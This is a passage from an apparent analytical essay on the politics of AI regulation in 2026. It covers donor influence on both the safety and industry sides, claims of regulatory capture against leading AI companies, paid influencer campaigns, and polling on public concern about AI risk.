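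The analysis is good evidence that organisations with money at stake helped to spread the attacks, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated them. Coxon's thread drew so much attention that people would have responded in the same week without any coordination. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. Keyword searches also miss critics who use other words. A similar count of tweets by safety advocates would probably show a rise at the same time, and Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the advocates' side too.

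Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, gives more direct evidence of hidden payments. It reports that over 80 influencers were likely paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most posts did not disclose a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. The report comes from the same publisher, which has a stake in the issue, and most of the payments remain quite uncertain, but a disclosed advertisement is much stronger evidence than a rise in tweets.

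### A few donors

Sacks and his allies are right that a small number of people, above all the couple behind Coefficient Giving, fund much of the AI-safety field and so have a lot of influence over it. The same objection applies more strongly to Leading the Future, because three households supplied nearly all its reported money. Its donors also own large stakes in companies that regulation could affect, whereas most safety donors would gain little financially from an audit law. Anthropic and its employees are the important exception. Donors' motives are a reason to check either side's arguments more carefully, but they don't prove those arguments wrong.

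Safety advocates have criticised their own side's secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action was not for elections, so at least $5.5 million of the group's money must have come from donors it had not named. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so the criticism comes from a sympathetic outlet. Public First Action wants AI companies to open their files to outsiders, which makes it hard for the group to justify hiding its own donors. By June, it said it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), only a quarter of it from Anthropic.

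The alliance with Anthropic has a political drawback, in addition to the worry about fuelling a race that some specialists raised in *Big Picture AI Safety*. When a leading company becomes the best-known donor to the campaign for regulation, critics can more easily present the whole campaign as that company's business strategy.

### Whether regulation favours the leading companies

Regulatory capture would be a good strategy for a leading AI company if the rules were a heavier burden on its smaller competitors. Audits have this effect to some extent, because the same fee is a hundred times as large a share of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year as for one that earns $50 billion. The big companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology, so they are likely to have a lot of influence over the standards.

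Alexander, who had accepted a similar trade-off in 2022, rejects the idea that the warnings are a trick. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), he argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon each risked a fortune in shares when they left their companies.

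Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. In 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence, and in 2017 he was talking about the need for AI developers to cooperate. Finally, Alexander argues that frightening the public would be a very stupid way to make money.

The evidence about 2013 is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its products or hold back its competitors. But Alexander's argument is mainly about sincerity, and rules can favour incumbents even when everyone who supports them is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition.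 Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023. On this view, Amodei could sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from the rules he supports.

Whether regulation helps incumbents therefore depends on the rules. Disclosure and audit laws give them little advantage over start-ups, because these laws mostly exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest burden on the largest developers, the companies that Sacks accuses of wanting regulation. They would also have to let outsiders read their files, which a company seeking only an advantage over start-ups would be unlikely to choose.

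The charge of regulatory capture is much stronger against a power to block models. Anthropic said in July that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a proposal open to Jeremy Howard's objection to licensing. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down has a similar problem, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce are acting like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Sacks warned about this kind of coordination in September 2026, when he again accused the companies of regulatory capture. If the danger is real, the benefit of slowing down could still outweigh the harm to competition, but governments would need to supervise the agreement and let new companies in.

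### What the public thinks

Opinion polls cast doubt on the theory that a few donors have manufactured concern about AI. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In September, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Advertising and activism may have contributed to this concern, but almost two thirds of the country is a far broader group than the left-leaning graduates the administration was attacking. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration's attacks began, but they may have had nothing to do with the increase, since Coxon's thread and the attack on Hugging Face were in the news at the same time.

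The polls don't show that the public's fears are accurate, and "moderate risk" could mean a one-in-1,000 chance to one person and a one-in-five chance to another. The polls are also a poor guide to how people vote. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the research firm Blue Rose, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. That low ranking helps to explain why the millions of dollars spent for or against AI influenced so few races. According to Johnston, Blue Rose later found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

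A legislator can conclude from this that supporting AI safeguards is unlikely to lose many votes, but also that few voters would punish a weak law. Angry voters may notice whether Congress passes something called an AI safety act without asking who chooses the auditor. Companies and safety groups will care a lot about who chooses the auditor, and they will keep paying lobbyists after the election.
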